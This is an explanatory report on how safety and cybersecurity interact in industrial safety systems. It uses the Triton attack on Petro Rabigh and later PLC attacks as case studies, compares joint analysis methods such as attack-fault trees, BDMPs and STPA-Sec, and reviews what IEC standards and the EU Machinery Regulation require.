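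A Saudi Aramco team that included Gutmanis found unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, and then found Triton. Petro Rabigh brought in the American security company FireEye to clean up. The intruders deleted some of their traces but kept trying to keep their access even after the plant changed its passwords. Gutmanis later said that the team could not rely on the integrity of the safety systems, according to WaterISAC, a security body for water utilities. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders also got back into a file server after the August shutdown to collect information on how the plant had responded.

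### The layers that failed

Gutmanis described the plant's architecture as secure on paper, but the accounts in Dark Reading and E&E News show that little of it worked.

| Layer | What it should have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall and buffer network | Keep office traffic out of the control network | Its configuration let the intruders through |
| Remote access | Admit authorised users only | The intruders compromised it |
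| Antivirus software | Alert staff to an intrusion | It flagged a password-stealing tool, but the intruders stayed |
| Key switches | Block reprogramming during normal operation | Staff had left six controllers in programming mode |
| Investigation in June | Find the cause of an unexplained trip | It found no fault, and the plant restarted |

E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the Triconex controllers whose key switches were in the programming position. Staff have to turn the key at the controller itself, which the podcast Darknet Diaries puts at ten minutes' walk from the control room. The podcast guesses that staff left the keys turned to avoid the walk. Leaving the key in that position would also lower the achieved security level of the vessel's trip.

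Correct use of the key would have made the attack much harder but not impossible, because staff occasionally have to reprogram a safety controller and an intruder can wait until they do. Turning the key back afterwards would not have helped. According to an updated US government analysis quoted in the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2018), the malware, once installed, could change the controller in any key position, including the one for normal running.

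Several security specialists also blamed poor organisation. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX told Dark Reading that nobody had clearly defined which team had to make sure that the security controls were in place and effective. IEC TR 63069's definition of the security environment doesn't assign that responsibility either.

### Why the plant shut down safely

The controllers had redundant processors, which checked that they were running the same application code. On 4 August that check failed, and the controllers brought the process to a safe state, as designed for any internal disagreement. Engineers include such checks to detect faulty processors, but the FBI attributes this failure to software bugs in the Triton malware.

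This qualifies Mentré's argument that safety engineering inside a device cannot help once an attacker has replaced its software. At Petro Rabigh it helped because the replacement was faulty. A working version would presumably have put the same valid code on every processor and passed the check. Gutmanis said the company had been lucky, and that seems right, since the safety design caused a shutdown only because the attackers had made a mistake.

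The attackers almost certainly did not want the shutdown. According to FireEye's first analysis, quoted by TechTarget, they could have stopped the plant with a simple command but instead tried repeatedly to install working logic of their own. Their aim is less clear. HM Treasury's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2022) cites evidence that they were trying to cause a highly dangerous physical event, possibly an explosion, by disabling the safety systems. Sources told E&E News that the attackers meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment. The difference matters little for the safety calculation, because a trip under an attacker's control cannot count as protection in either case.

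The attack is also a real example of protection layers losing their independence. Investigators concluded that the intruders had reached both the control system and the safety system. An early US government report, quoted by SecurityWeek, warned that degrading both at the same time could cause physical harm to people, property or the environment. A LOPA for the refinery would ordinarily have counted the two systems as separate layers, but for some weeks the same people could tamper with both.

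### Who was responsible

Iran was the first suspect because it had a motive and its hackers had probed the company's network. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) later concluded with high confidence that a Russian state institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, had supported the intrusion. An internet address registered to the institute was used in the activity, someone linked to the institute appeared to have tested the intruders' tools, and the intruders created files at times that matched a Moscow working day. FireEye had no specific proof that the institute wrote Triton itself, and it could not rule out that employees had acted without permission, though it thought this unlikely.

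The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. In March 2022 the United States unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and Britain sanctioned the institute the same day. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the indictment alleges that Gladkikh and others designed Triton so that the refinery could run unsafely while appearing normal, and that in 2018 they tried and failed to break into an American company that ran similar refineries. No account of the case describes a trial.

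A plant owner can use the attribution mainly to decide what kind of attacker to plan for. A state institute that tailors its tools to one controller model and firmware version fits the description of an SL 4 attacker. A firewall chosen to stop casual intruders could not have been enough against it, although the open firewall and the forgotten keys would have let in someone much less skilled.

### Two readings of Triton

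A defender of the security-environment principle can argue that Petro Rabigh never had a security environment, because its countermeasures were not effective, and that the lesson is to implement them properly. IEC TR 63069 appeared almost two years after the attack, so the plant could not have followed it, but its demands on the security team would have covered most of what went wrong. The FBI's advice to owners after Triton consists largely of ordinary precautions, such as keeping the safety network isolated, locking the cabinets, auditing the keys and showing operators an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had already issued much the same advice about the alarm and the key after the attack became public.

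Critics such as Ladkin and Thomas, who objected to the assumption itself, could point to the same facts. The environment was sound on paper, and it failed without anyone knowing. A safety engineer who calculated the PFDavg of an affected safety function between 2 June and 4 August would have got the same answer as a year earlier, and the laboratory's tests would have supported it. The chance of an ordinary dangerous pressure rise during those nine weeks was about 0.017. If the vessel's trip had been useless throughout, that would have been seventeen years' worth of the risk that the owner tolerates.

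Both readings are partly right. The first explains how the intruders got in, and it would be unfair to blame the principle for a misconfigured firewall. The second explains why they stayed, and it exposes a real weakness in the principle, which lets the safety team assume that countermeasures are effective but provides no way to notice when they no longer are. A safety team might have found Triton in June if it had treated every unexplained trip as a possible breach and compared the running program with the approved copy before restarting, but that assumption would not have prompted it to do so.

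Triton is therefore stronger evidence against using the assumption without checking it than against having two teams. It is also a single case, discovered because the malware had bugs. Working malware might have stayed hidden until an accident, and investigators might then have blamed the equipment, as they did in June. The small number of known attacks on safety systems is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

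### Attacks since Triton

The group behind Triton remained active. Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active, researchers warn* reports that FireEye later found traces of the group in a second critical facility. Schneider fixed the vulnerability in a controller version released in June 2018, but the FBI noted in 2022 that older versions were still in use and that a similar attack could work against other makes of controller.

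In 2026 another group, CyberAv3ngers, interfered with safety logic. US agencies link the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In late 2023 it had compromised at least 75 industrial devices, typically leaving an ideological message on the screen. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory by several agencies, describes a more dangerous campaign against controllers from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. 1898 & Co.'s *Iran-affiliated threat actors targeting critical infrastructure programmable logic controllers* (2026) reports that the agencies updated the advisory on 22 July after finding malicious program modules that had disabled alarm and shutdown logic at a confirmed victim's site. The consultancy infers that the attackers want physical consequences, which is plausible because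 a spy would gain little by disabling a shutdown function.

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, traces how the CyberAv3ngers group prepared to target water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. According to IntelFusions' summary of the findings, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building up rented servers with commercial engineering software on them, and probably used that software to connect to controllers that their owners had left open to the internet. The group needed no malware of its own, and its traffic could look like an engineer's normal work.

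The advisories concern programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that usually run ordinary control, whereas Triton attacked a dedicated safety controller. Where one such device runs both the process and its shutdown logic, the plant's design has already removed the independence between them. An intruder who breaks into that one machine can cause a dangerous condition and remove the protection against it. These attacks also require less skill than Triton, which took a team that had studied one controller model closely. Anyone with the right commercial software can compromise an exposed controller.

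Unit 42's report does not establish that every target was compromised or that any physical damage occurred, as Wes (2026), in *[SIGNALS WEEKLY] CyberAv3ngers* points out. Wes also advises keeping the incident open until qualified engineers have checked the control and safety logic, because a network team can confirm that it has closed the intruder's way in without knowing what program the controller is running. The same advice would have suited Petro Rabigh in June 2017.

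## What does joint analysis find that separate analysis misses?

The Triton attack at Petro Rabigh needed both an intruder and key switches that staff had carelessly left in the programming position. A safety team that studies only faults and a security team that studies only attackers can both miss such a combination, even if each works carefully.

Joint analysis covers accidental failures and deliberate attacks in one analysis or one shared model. IEC TR 63069 instead recommends layered separation, in which the safety and security teams keep separate analyses and tell each other about their assumptions and conflicts. Several methods fall between these two approaches.

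### Four relations

Researchers commonly distinguish four relations between safety and security. *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* (Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues) illustrates them with the front door of a house. The owner has to lock it against burglars but must be able to get out in a fire, so the requirements conflict. A fire door improves both safety and security because it holds back flames and is harder to break down. All four relations also occur on the vessel.

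| Relation | Meaning | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | One kind of protection works only if the other does | The trip protects the vessel only if intruders cannot rewrite its program |
| Reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | Comparing the running program with the approved copy reveals both corrupted memory and tampering |
| Antagonism | Measures for the two conflict | A gateway that checks pressure readings can make the trip too slow |
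| Independence | Neither affects the other | A dike around the tank does not change who can log in to the workstation |

Stoelinga and colleagues consider conditional dependence always present, since a lock has to work mechanically and a safety device has to resist tampering. IEC TR 63069 handles this by assuming that the countermeasures are effective. Antagonism is harder for separate teams to handle, because the combined design can fail even when each team meets its own requirements.

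The choice of relation can change the result of an assessment. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) applies the four relations to bowties, diagrams with an event's causes on one side and its consequences on the other. In its case study, the same events led to very different results depending on how they interacted.

The definitions are still imprecise. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) tried to make them more precise in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* by defining each relation between events. For example, two events are statistically independent if the probability of both happening equals the product of their separate probabilities. The calculation of the vessel's accident rate uses this rule.

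### A combined fault and attack tree

In a fault tree, gates link the accident at the top to its causes below. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one. An attack tree has the same form, with the attacker's goal at the top. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021) showed that the simplest fault trees and attack trees are mathematically equivalent when they carry no numerical values, which supports Ladkin's view that they are essentially one technique.

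For the vessel, the top event is a burst. An AND gate sits below it because the pressure must rise dangerously and the trip must fail to stop it. The safety team lists faults that could cause each event, such as a control fault that closes the outlet valve, or a seized inlet valve. The security team then adds attacks that could have the same effect. An intruder on a shared engineering workstation could command the outlet valve to close and, if the key is in the programming position, could also rewrite the trip's program.

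The analysts next list the cut sets, the combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident. These fall into four kinds, according to their causes.

| Why the pressure rises | Why the trip fails | Who would find it working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Fault | Safety team |
| Fault | Intruder | Possibly nobody |
| Intruder | Fault | Possibly nobody |
| Intruder | Intruder | Security team |

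The mixed rows can matter as much as the others. The second row includes an intruder who disables the trip, whether or not they want an accident, and leaves it disabled until an ordinary pressure rise occurs. If an intruder disables the trip once in a hundred years and nobody notices for a year, this adds 0.001 accidents a year, twice the 0.0005 from faults alone.

A security team that has received the hazards and worst consequences, as IEC TR 63069 recommends, would protect the trip even without joint analysis. But it would be less likely to notice that the workstation appears under both branches of the AND gate. In the combined tree, one break-in and one forgotten key are enough, although the fault tree alone seems to require two unrelated failures.

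Calculating probabilities for the tree is harder, because safety and security analysts calculate OR gates differently. Suppose an intruder can reach the workstation through a remote connection, with a 30% chance of success, or through an infected memory stick, with a 20% chance. A fault tree treats the two as independent chance events and gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44. An attack tree gives 0.3, assuming the attacker picks the route more likely to succeed. The right answer depends on whether the attacker can try both, and Stoelinga and colleagues warn against combining the two kinds of tree without settling this.

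*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) assigns probabilities to component failures and costs to attack steps within one tree. An analyst can therefore study how the chance of an accident depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend.

Ordinary trees also cannot represent antagonism, because they cannot show that preventing one event causes another. Kolb and colleagues note that adding a NOT gate would solve this. They also modelled the locked door in Event-B, a mathematical language for specifying systems. One rule opened the door in a fire and another kept it shut during a burglary. Analysing the rules showed that the design was consistent only if a fire and a burglary never happened together. That is a poor assumption, since a burglar can set off the fire alarm to release the lock.

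### Adding time to the tree

A plain tree also leaves out how one event changes the chance of the next. Bouissou's *Dynamic Graphical Models for Security and Safety Joint Modeling* (2015) calls the results of such trees very coarse for this reason. Bouissou, an engineer at the French electricity company EDF, helped develop an alternative called Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMPs). According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Bouissou and Bon invented BDMPs in 2003 for reliability studies, and Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou adapted them to security in 2010. *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010) applied them to safety and security together.

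In a BDMP, each event at the bottom of the tree is a random process that can be idle or active, and links called triggers activate it. On the vessel, the step "intruder rewrites the trip's program" stays idle until the intruder reaches the workstation. It then takes a random time, whose average the analyst supplies. The analyst supplies a probability for anything that is either true or false at that moment, such as the key being in the programming position. Hardware failures work the same way, so a backup device can have a lower failure rate while it is on standby.

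Modelling how long an attack step takes lets the owner compare detection times. If an intruder needs ten days on average to rewrite the program, and the time follows the exponential distribution usual in such models, the chance of success within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). The intruder has about a 50% chance of success if staff remove them after seven days, and about 10% if staff remove them after one day. A plain tree with one fixed probability for this step would not show the difference.

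Bouissou, Kriaa and Piètre-Cambacédès (2015), in the slides for the same talk, apply the method to a pipeline whose rupture would cause pollution. Local controllers run its pumps and valves and report to a control centre. The modelled chance of pollution was about 0.02 in a year. The table shows the most likely scenario of each kind.

| Kind | What happens | Probability in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | An intruder takes over a local controller, falsifies its data, raises the pumping pressure and shuts a valve | 0.0131 |
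| Mixed | An intruder falsifies the same data but fails to raise the pressure, and the pipe later breaks by accident | 0.000403 |
| Accident | The pipe breaks and a faulty sensor reading prevents the shutdown | 0.0000198 |

The mixed scenario is about twenty times as likely as the accidental one. A safety team that assumed the countermeasures were effective would leave it out. A security team might dismiss it because the attempt to burst the pipe failed, even though the attack disabled protection that the pipeline needed later.

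These probabilities depend on assumed inputs, including an attack about once in five years and an accidental break about once in ten years. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, the mixed scenario would be about a fifth as likely as the accidental one. The model is good evidence that mixed scenarios exist and can matter, but weak evidence of how much they matter on a real pipeline.

The slides also give an example of reinforcement, in which the designers could let the local controllers shut the pipeline down without waiting for the control centre. This safety measure reduced the chance of pollution by 13%, and an attacker would have to disable it as well. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism*, the 2014 paper on the pipeline, presents the method as a way to rank risks of any origin so that an owner can spend first on the largest.

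### STPA-Sec

Some accidents involve neither a broken component nor an intruder. The vessel's gateway, for example, can delay the trip too long while working exactly as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety method that treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not a part has broken. Young and Leveson extended it to deliberate causes under the name STPA-Sec. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes their reasoning that security is another property of the same system.

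The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent, which for the vessel might be injury, a gas release and lost production. It then names the dangerous conditions that lead to them, such as gas flowing into a vessel whose pressure is already too high. Next it draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The drawing would include the logic solver and inlet valve, the control system and outlet valve, the operators, and the engineers who can change the trip's program.

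For every command, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe: it is not given when needed; it is given when it does harm; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The team looks for causes, both accidental and deliberate, only after this step.

| Unsafe action of the trip | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the inlet valve open at high pressure | A programmer set the limit too high | An intruder raised the limit |
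| Closes the valve too late | The gateway resends a lost reading | An intruder floods the network |
| Closes the valve at normal pressure | The transmitter has a loose cable | An intruder interrupts the signal |
| Lets the valve reopen too soon | An operator resets the trip by mistake | An intruder sends a reset command |

Some remedies address both operator error and deliberate attack. If a hard-wired pressure switch blocked every reset until the pressure had fallen, neither a hasty operator nor an intruder on the network could reopen the valve too soon. The team can choose this remedy without estimating how often attacks will occur.

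Operators' commands need the same analysis. Setting a bypass is unsafe whenever the pressure could rise, and staff can be led to set one by repeated false trips that make them distrust the equipment. The team can therefore find an attack in which an intruder causes shutdowns until someone disables the trip. A fault tree built from component failures could easily omit this attack, since every component works and a person sets the bypass in good faith.

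The developers of STPA have reported that it finds the loss scenarios that fault trees find, as well as many that involve no component failure, and that it takes less effort. Their evaluations were about accidents, so they do not establish how well STPA-Sec finds attacks.

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for leaving out security problems that do not affect safety directly, such as loss of confidentiality, and for giving too little guidance on information security. On the vessel, a stolen copy of the trip's program causes no unsafe action, but it could help an intruder prepare one. STPA-Sec also does not produce a failure probability, so the owner still needs the PFDavg calculation to choose a SIL.

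### Reviewing hazards together

Intermediate methods keep both teams and their standards but have the teams work through the same list of hazards. The simplest is a security review of the process hazard analysis (PHA), the general name for studies such as HAZOP. ISA (2016) describes it as a series of checks on each scenario the safety team has recorded.

The analyst first checks whether hacking could bring about the scenario's cause. If not, the analyst moves to the next scenario. If so, the analyst checks the safeguards. Control loops, functions of the safety instrumented system and operators' responses to alarms generally count as hackable, while mechanical devices such as relief valves do not. If at least one safeguard cannot be hacked, the analyst moves to the next scenario. If the cause and all the safeguards are hackable, the analyst assigns a security level (SL) according to the severity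 of the consequence.

An intruder in the control system can close the vessel's outlet valve, so the cause is hackable. Both safeguards, the trip and the operators' response to a high-pressure alarm, are also hackable. Someone could therefore cause a gas release entirely through a cyberattack, which probably calls for a high security level (SL).

The owner can instead add a safeguard without software. Marszal, in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, lists several for a pump that could overpressurise a pipe:

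- piping that can withstand more pressure than the pump can produce
- a relief valve that sends the excess back to the inlet or to a safe place
- a relay that cuts the power when the motor draws an abnormal current
- an analogue copy of the safety function, built from an analogue transmitter, a relay and a solenoid valve.

The analogue copy is close to the old relay logic, with the same drawbacks, but it has no program for an intruder to change.

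ISA's 2017 technical report on the security of safety systems includes a similar procedure, called cyber PHA. ISAGCA explains that the assessor uses the hazard analysis to find the worst consequences and the scenarios in which the initiating event and every barrier are hackable.

Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for critical infrastructure, applies a similar idea to a whole organisation. The organisation's staff first choose the few events it could not survive. They map the systems and suppliers involved, work out how a capable attacker would cause each event, and then change the engineering so that the attack cannot have that effect. The vessel's owner would list a gas release but might leave out the theft of a customer database.

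All these methods start from hazards that someone has already recorded. If the HAZOP team never considered ten inlet valves closing at once, because no ordinary fault would close them all, reviewers will not find that attack in its records. They therefore need to ask which events an intruder could combine, even if those events would almost never happen together by accident.

### The relief valve calculation

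The PHA review treats a relief valve as simply not hackable, but the accident calculation can show how much the valve helps. Without one, random failures and attacks together gave the vessel an accident rate of 0.0015 a year. Suppose the owner fits a relief valve with a PFDavg of 0.01.

accident rate = 0.0015 × 0.01 = 0.000015 a year

That is one accident in about 67,000 years, well within the tolerable limit of one in 1,000 years. A trip ten times as reliable reduced the rate only to 0.00105 a year, slightly above that limit.

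The multiplication holds only if the relief valve fails independently of the trip and an intruder cannot affect it. The relief valve must also be large enough for the worst pressure rise an intruder could cause, which may be faster than any in the HAZOP. Engineers may have sized it for one stuck valve, but an intruder in the control system could shut the outlet and open every inlet. The relief valve must also discharge somewhere safe, such as a flare, or it would itself cause a gas release.

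Maintenance can also make the relief valve unavailable. If staff close a hand valve in front of it for 1% of the year while the process keeps running, the chance that the relief valve is unavailable roughly doubles to 0.02. The accident rate rises to 0.00003 a year, which is still low. If they forget to reopen the hand valve, the rate returns to 0.0015 a year.

### What the comparisons found

Kolb and colleagues carried out the most detailed comparison of joint models. They searched publications up to 2020 for work on safety and security, then narrowed the 4,997 results with further search terms. Three reviewers independently assessed the selected papers and included those that at least two of them agreed on. They found fourteen modelling methods.

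Seven of the fourteen combined fault trees with attack trees. Only five could express all four relations, among them BDMPs and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others). The developers had mostly joined existing models, and none of the fourteen had a new element for interactions between safety and security or a new measure of them.

The test cases were also small, with at most 24 gates in a tree and fewer than twenty parts in most examples. This is a serious gap, because separate safety and security analyses have both been tested in large case studies. A method that works on a locked door or one pipeline may become unmanageable in a refinery.

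The gap remained four years later. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) adds defences to the combined tree and applies it to a ground service for satellites. It repeats a 2023 survey's finding that no model precisely represents the interactions between safety and security, and that large case studies are lacking.

Newer work has improved the tools and the mathematics. The toolchain in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* generates combined attack and fault trees for systems that reconfigure themselves while running. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) applies copulas, functions that describe how strongly two uncertain quantities depend on each other, to connected and automated vehicles. It tests five kinds of dependence in simulations. Such a model could replace the assumption of independence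 in the vessel analysis with a measured dependence, but the owner would need data on attacks and failures occurring together, which hardly any plant has.

Tantawy and colleagues come closest to a numerical comparison on one plant. They showed how far a calculation without attacks understated the required risk reduction, and they also followed a design through a joint process. In their reactor example, the safety function had to reduce risk by a factor of 500. They assumed that the engineers produced a design with a factor of 600, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin. In a security assessment of that design, the estimated chance of a successful direct attack was 0.4% instead of 0.3%, although the link to the control system had become safer. This raised the required factor to about 650, which the design did not meet.

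A safety team given the target of 500 but not told about the security assessment would have approved the design. However, separate teams would also have found the fault if they had compared results before construction. The example supports a final check on the finished design more than merging the teams, and its attack probabilities were illustrative.

None of these studies had one group of engineers analyse a plant jointly and another analyse it separately, then counted what each group found and how long it took. The case for joint analysis therefore rests on worked examples, in which the method's developers usually chose the system. These examples show that joint analysis can find mixed scenarios, shared causes and conflicts, but not how many of these two competent teams working separately would miss.

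### What joint analysis costs

Model size is the most obvious drawback of joint analysis. Bouissou and colleagues reported in 2015 that the largest BDMP anyone had analysed by exploring its sequences of events had about 300 bottom-level events. At ten events per safety function, a model of that size would cover about thirty functions, but a large plant has hundreds.

Software can leave out events that no longer matter. If any one of ten attacks would give an intruder access, the other nine change nothing once one has succeeded. Ignoring them reduces the number of sequences in the slides' example from 9,864,100 to 10, but the number still grows as equipment is added. A more practical approach is to screen the plant with a PHA review first and build a detailed joint model only for severe scenarios in which the cause and every safeguard are hackable.

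Joint analysis also needs scarce expertise. Kolb and colleagues describe the STPA-based security analysis they reviewed as manual and dependent on people who know the system well. Few engineers can judge both how fast a reaction heats up and how an intruder might get through a firewall, so a joint workshop takes time from two sets of specialists. But layered separation needs many of the same people when the teams consolidate their requirements, and problems found then may be more expensive to fix. Joint work therefore adds less time and expense than it first appears to, at least for the most dangerous parts of a plant.

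The two fields also measure risk differently. One method that Tantawy and colleagues reviewed gives failures a probability but rates attacks as low, medium or high. A PFDavg of 0.005 can't be multiplied by a rating of "medium". Because reliable attack data is lacking, Stoelinga and colleagues propose combining expert judgement with the available data in ways that keep the uncertainty visible.

An owner can still use the cut sets without any probabilities. If one stolen password is enough to burst the vessel, the owner has reason to change the design whether the theft is expected once in ten years or once in a thousand. The lack of probabilities becomes a problem again when the owner has to decide which of two designs without such obvious weaknesses is worth paying for.

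The members of WG 20 who favoured separation worried most that every new threat would reopen the safety case. Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework offers a compromise. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety and security terminology, describes the framework as keeping the two assurance activities relatively independent and synchronising them so that each team gets the information it needs. The safety team would then hear about a new threat only if it affected the safety argument.

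A joint model can help the teams decide when that is the case. A newly published flaw in the firewall makes an existing attack step easier and needs a prompt response from the security team. If a new remote connection is added, both teams need to revisit the tree, because the connection adds a branch that nobody has examined.

The design also affects how often they have to do so. Suppose a new flaw makes breaches of the vessel's security environment ten times as frequent, at 0.1 a year. Without a relief valve, the accident rate rises to 0.0105 a year, more than ten times the tolerable rate, and the safety case no longer holds. With one, it rises to 0.000105, about a tenth of the tolerable rate. The security team would still have to fix the flaw, but the safety team would not have to redesign the trip.

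## Do standards and laws require separate or joint work?

None of the main standards and laws on industrial safety functions requires a joint analysis of faults and attacks. Most require or recommend coordinated work, in which the safety and security analyses stay separate but use each other's results. European product law mostly leaves the method open and holds the manufacturer responsible for the outcome.

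A law binds everyone within its scope, but an IEC standard binds a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company needs to meet only the requirements to claim conformity. IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), so following it does not create a legal presumption that a product is compliant. However, Britain's HSE has used conformity with IEC 61508 as a guideline for enforcement since the late 1990s when a system has caused harm.

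### The security clauses of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

The current editions of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 contain few clauses on security. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a critical book chapter, quotes the main ones:

| Clause | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-1, 7.4.2.3 | Consider malevolent or unauthorised action when determining hazards | Requirement |
| IEC 61508-1, 7.4.2.3 | Analyse security threats if such action is reasonably foreseeable | Recommendation |
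| IEC 61508-1, 7.5.2.2 | Analyse vulnerabilities, so as to specify security requirements, if there are threats | Recommendation |
| IEC 61511-1, 8.2.4 | Assess the security risks of the SIS | Requirement |
| IEC 61511-1, 11.2.12 | Make the SIS resilient against the risks identified | Requirement |
| IEC 61511-1, 11.7.3.2 | Protect access to programs, bypasses and diagnostics at the engineering interface | Requirement |

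Under IEC 61508, the vessel's safety team has to consider an intruder who closes the outlet valve. The team can then skip the threat analysis and still claim conformity, because the standard only recommends that analysis. Ladkin's proposal to make two security recommendations mandatory would have prevented this.

The requirement in 7.4.2.3 also rules out the literal separation that some members of WG 20 wanted, because a safety team cannot list malevolent causes of hazards without dealing with security. The requirement is still compatible with the security-environment principle, because the team can include the intruder among the causes of a pressure rise and calculate the trip's PFDavg on the assumption that countermeasures are effective.

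IEC 61511 is stricter. The assessment under 8.2.4 must describe the devices it covers, the threats, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and the measures taken. It must also determine whether the plant needs further risk reduction. A separate security team can do this, since a note allows the owner to include it in a wider assessment of the plant's automation. But 11.2.12 requires the SIS designer to act on the results. If the assessment shows that a maintenance laptop could rewrite the vessel's trip, the designer has to address this in the design, for instance by adding a key switch.

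The chapter compares these clauses with weaknesses that the British research institute Chatham House recorded at nuclear power plants in 2015, such as staff leaving factory-set passwords unchanged and charging their phones from USB ports in the control room. It concludes that the clauses are not enough to eliminate any of these weaknesses. This is a fair criticism of IEC 61508, which requires no specific security action after the hazard analysis. It is less fair to IEC 61511, because a competent assessment under 8.2.4 would find a factory-set password. However, as the chapter points out, the access rules in IEC 61511 don't specify who should have access.

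### The next edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 will do little to change this. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 still confines its security requirements to the hazard and risk analysis. If a cybersecurity assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable risk, the draft calls it "essential" to take protective measures in all relevant phases of the life cycle, but it does not use "shall", the word that marks a requirement. When an earlier draft came out in 2022, a message on the system-safety mailing list, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, warned that many people would be unhappy because cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out".

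The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains current in December 2026. IEC still lists Part 1 of the new edition as in development, although voting closed in November. IEC registered the final draft of Part 2 in May. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page expects the new edition in early 2027. The process industries have no replacement for IEC 61511 yet. The set IEC (2026) has sold since February still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment.

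### Guidance for particular industries

ISA-TR84.00.09, the ISA technical report on the security of safety systems, guides process plants, and notes in IEC 61511 refer readers to it. IEC TR 63069 recommends that safety and security teams exchange information, whereas the ISA report also offers a procedure, the cyber PHA, for working from recorded hazards to the attacks that could cause them. The choice of procedure is still open. In an episode of Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, Marszal compares the ISA report with IEC 62443 and presents the security PHA review as a practical way to meet clause 8.2.4. His comparison is not neutral, because he co-developed that review and is president of Kenexis.

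For machinery, IEC TS 63074 (2023) selects the parts of IEC 62443 that matter to safety-related control systems. It is narrower than IEC TR 63069 because it covers only security problems that could prevent a machine from operating safely. It also directs designers to vulnerabilities in the safety system and in other parts of the machine that could give an attacker access to it. Designers therefore examine the routes that a safety engineer following IEC TR 63069 could assume are closed. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, has adopted the text unchanged.

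IEC 62859 (2016) covers instrumentation and control systems in nuclear power plants. Its main difference from IEC TR 63069 is that it is a full international standard, with requirements for coordinating safety and cybersecurity. It starts from control systems designed primarily for safety and fits security measures into them. Teams that follow it try to avoid conflicts between safety and security and to find measures that serve both.

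Carmakers also have separate standards, ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity, and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires communication between the two disciplines. Unlike a chemical plant, a car has no professional owner who could put a security environment around it, so the manufacturer has to build the protection into the vehicle and maintain it.

| Text | Force | Kind of work |
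|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Standard, but mostly recommendations on security | Attacks enter the hazard analysis, and a separate threat analysis may follow |
| IEC 61511 (2016) | Standard with requirements | Coordinated: the SIS design must use the security assessment |
| IEC TR 63069 | Guidance | Coordinated, with separate analyses |
| ISA-TR84.00.09 | Guidance | Coordinated, with a shared review of hazards |
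| IEC TS 63074 | Technical specification | Coordinated, in one direction: security threats to safety |
| IEC 62859 | Standard with requirements | Coordinated in both directions |

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers assemblies that have a drive system and at least one moving part. The vessel is not machinery in this sense, but a motor-driven compressor that feeds gas into it would be. The compressor's controller might stop the motor whenever someone opens the guard over the drive belt. If an intruder disabled that safety function, a technician who opened the guard could lose a hand.

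Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, on protection against corruption, gives the compressor's manufacturer several duties:

- Connecting another device, on site or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Software and data that are critical for safety need adequate protection against accidental or intentional corruption, as does the hardware that gives access to them.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
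- It must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

Section 1.2.1 adds that control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. They must also be able to log interventions and new versions of safety software, and keep each record for five years.

These sections treat a corrupted memory chip and a sabotaged program as one problem, and the manufacturer has to cover both in the same technical documentation. They do not prescribe how the manufacturer organises its teams, but writing that documentation would be hard if the safety and security teams never spoke to each other.

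The duty to collect evidence could help after an unexplained shutdown like the one at Petro Rabigh in June 2017. A protected log of program changes might have shown investigators that someone had altered the program.

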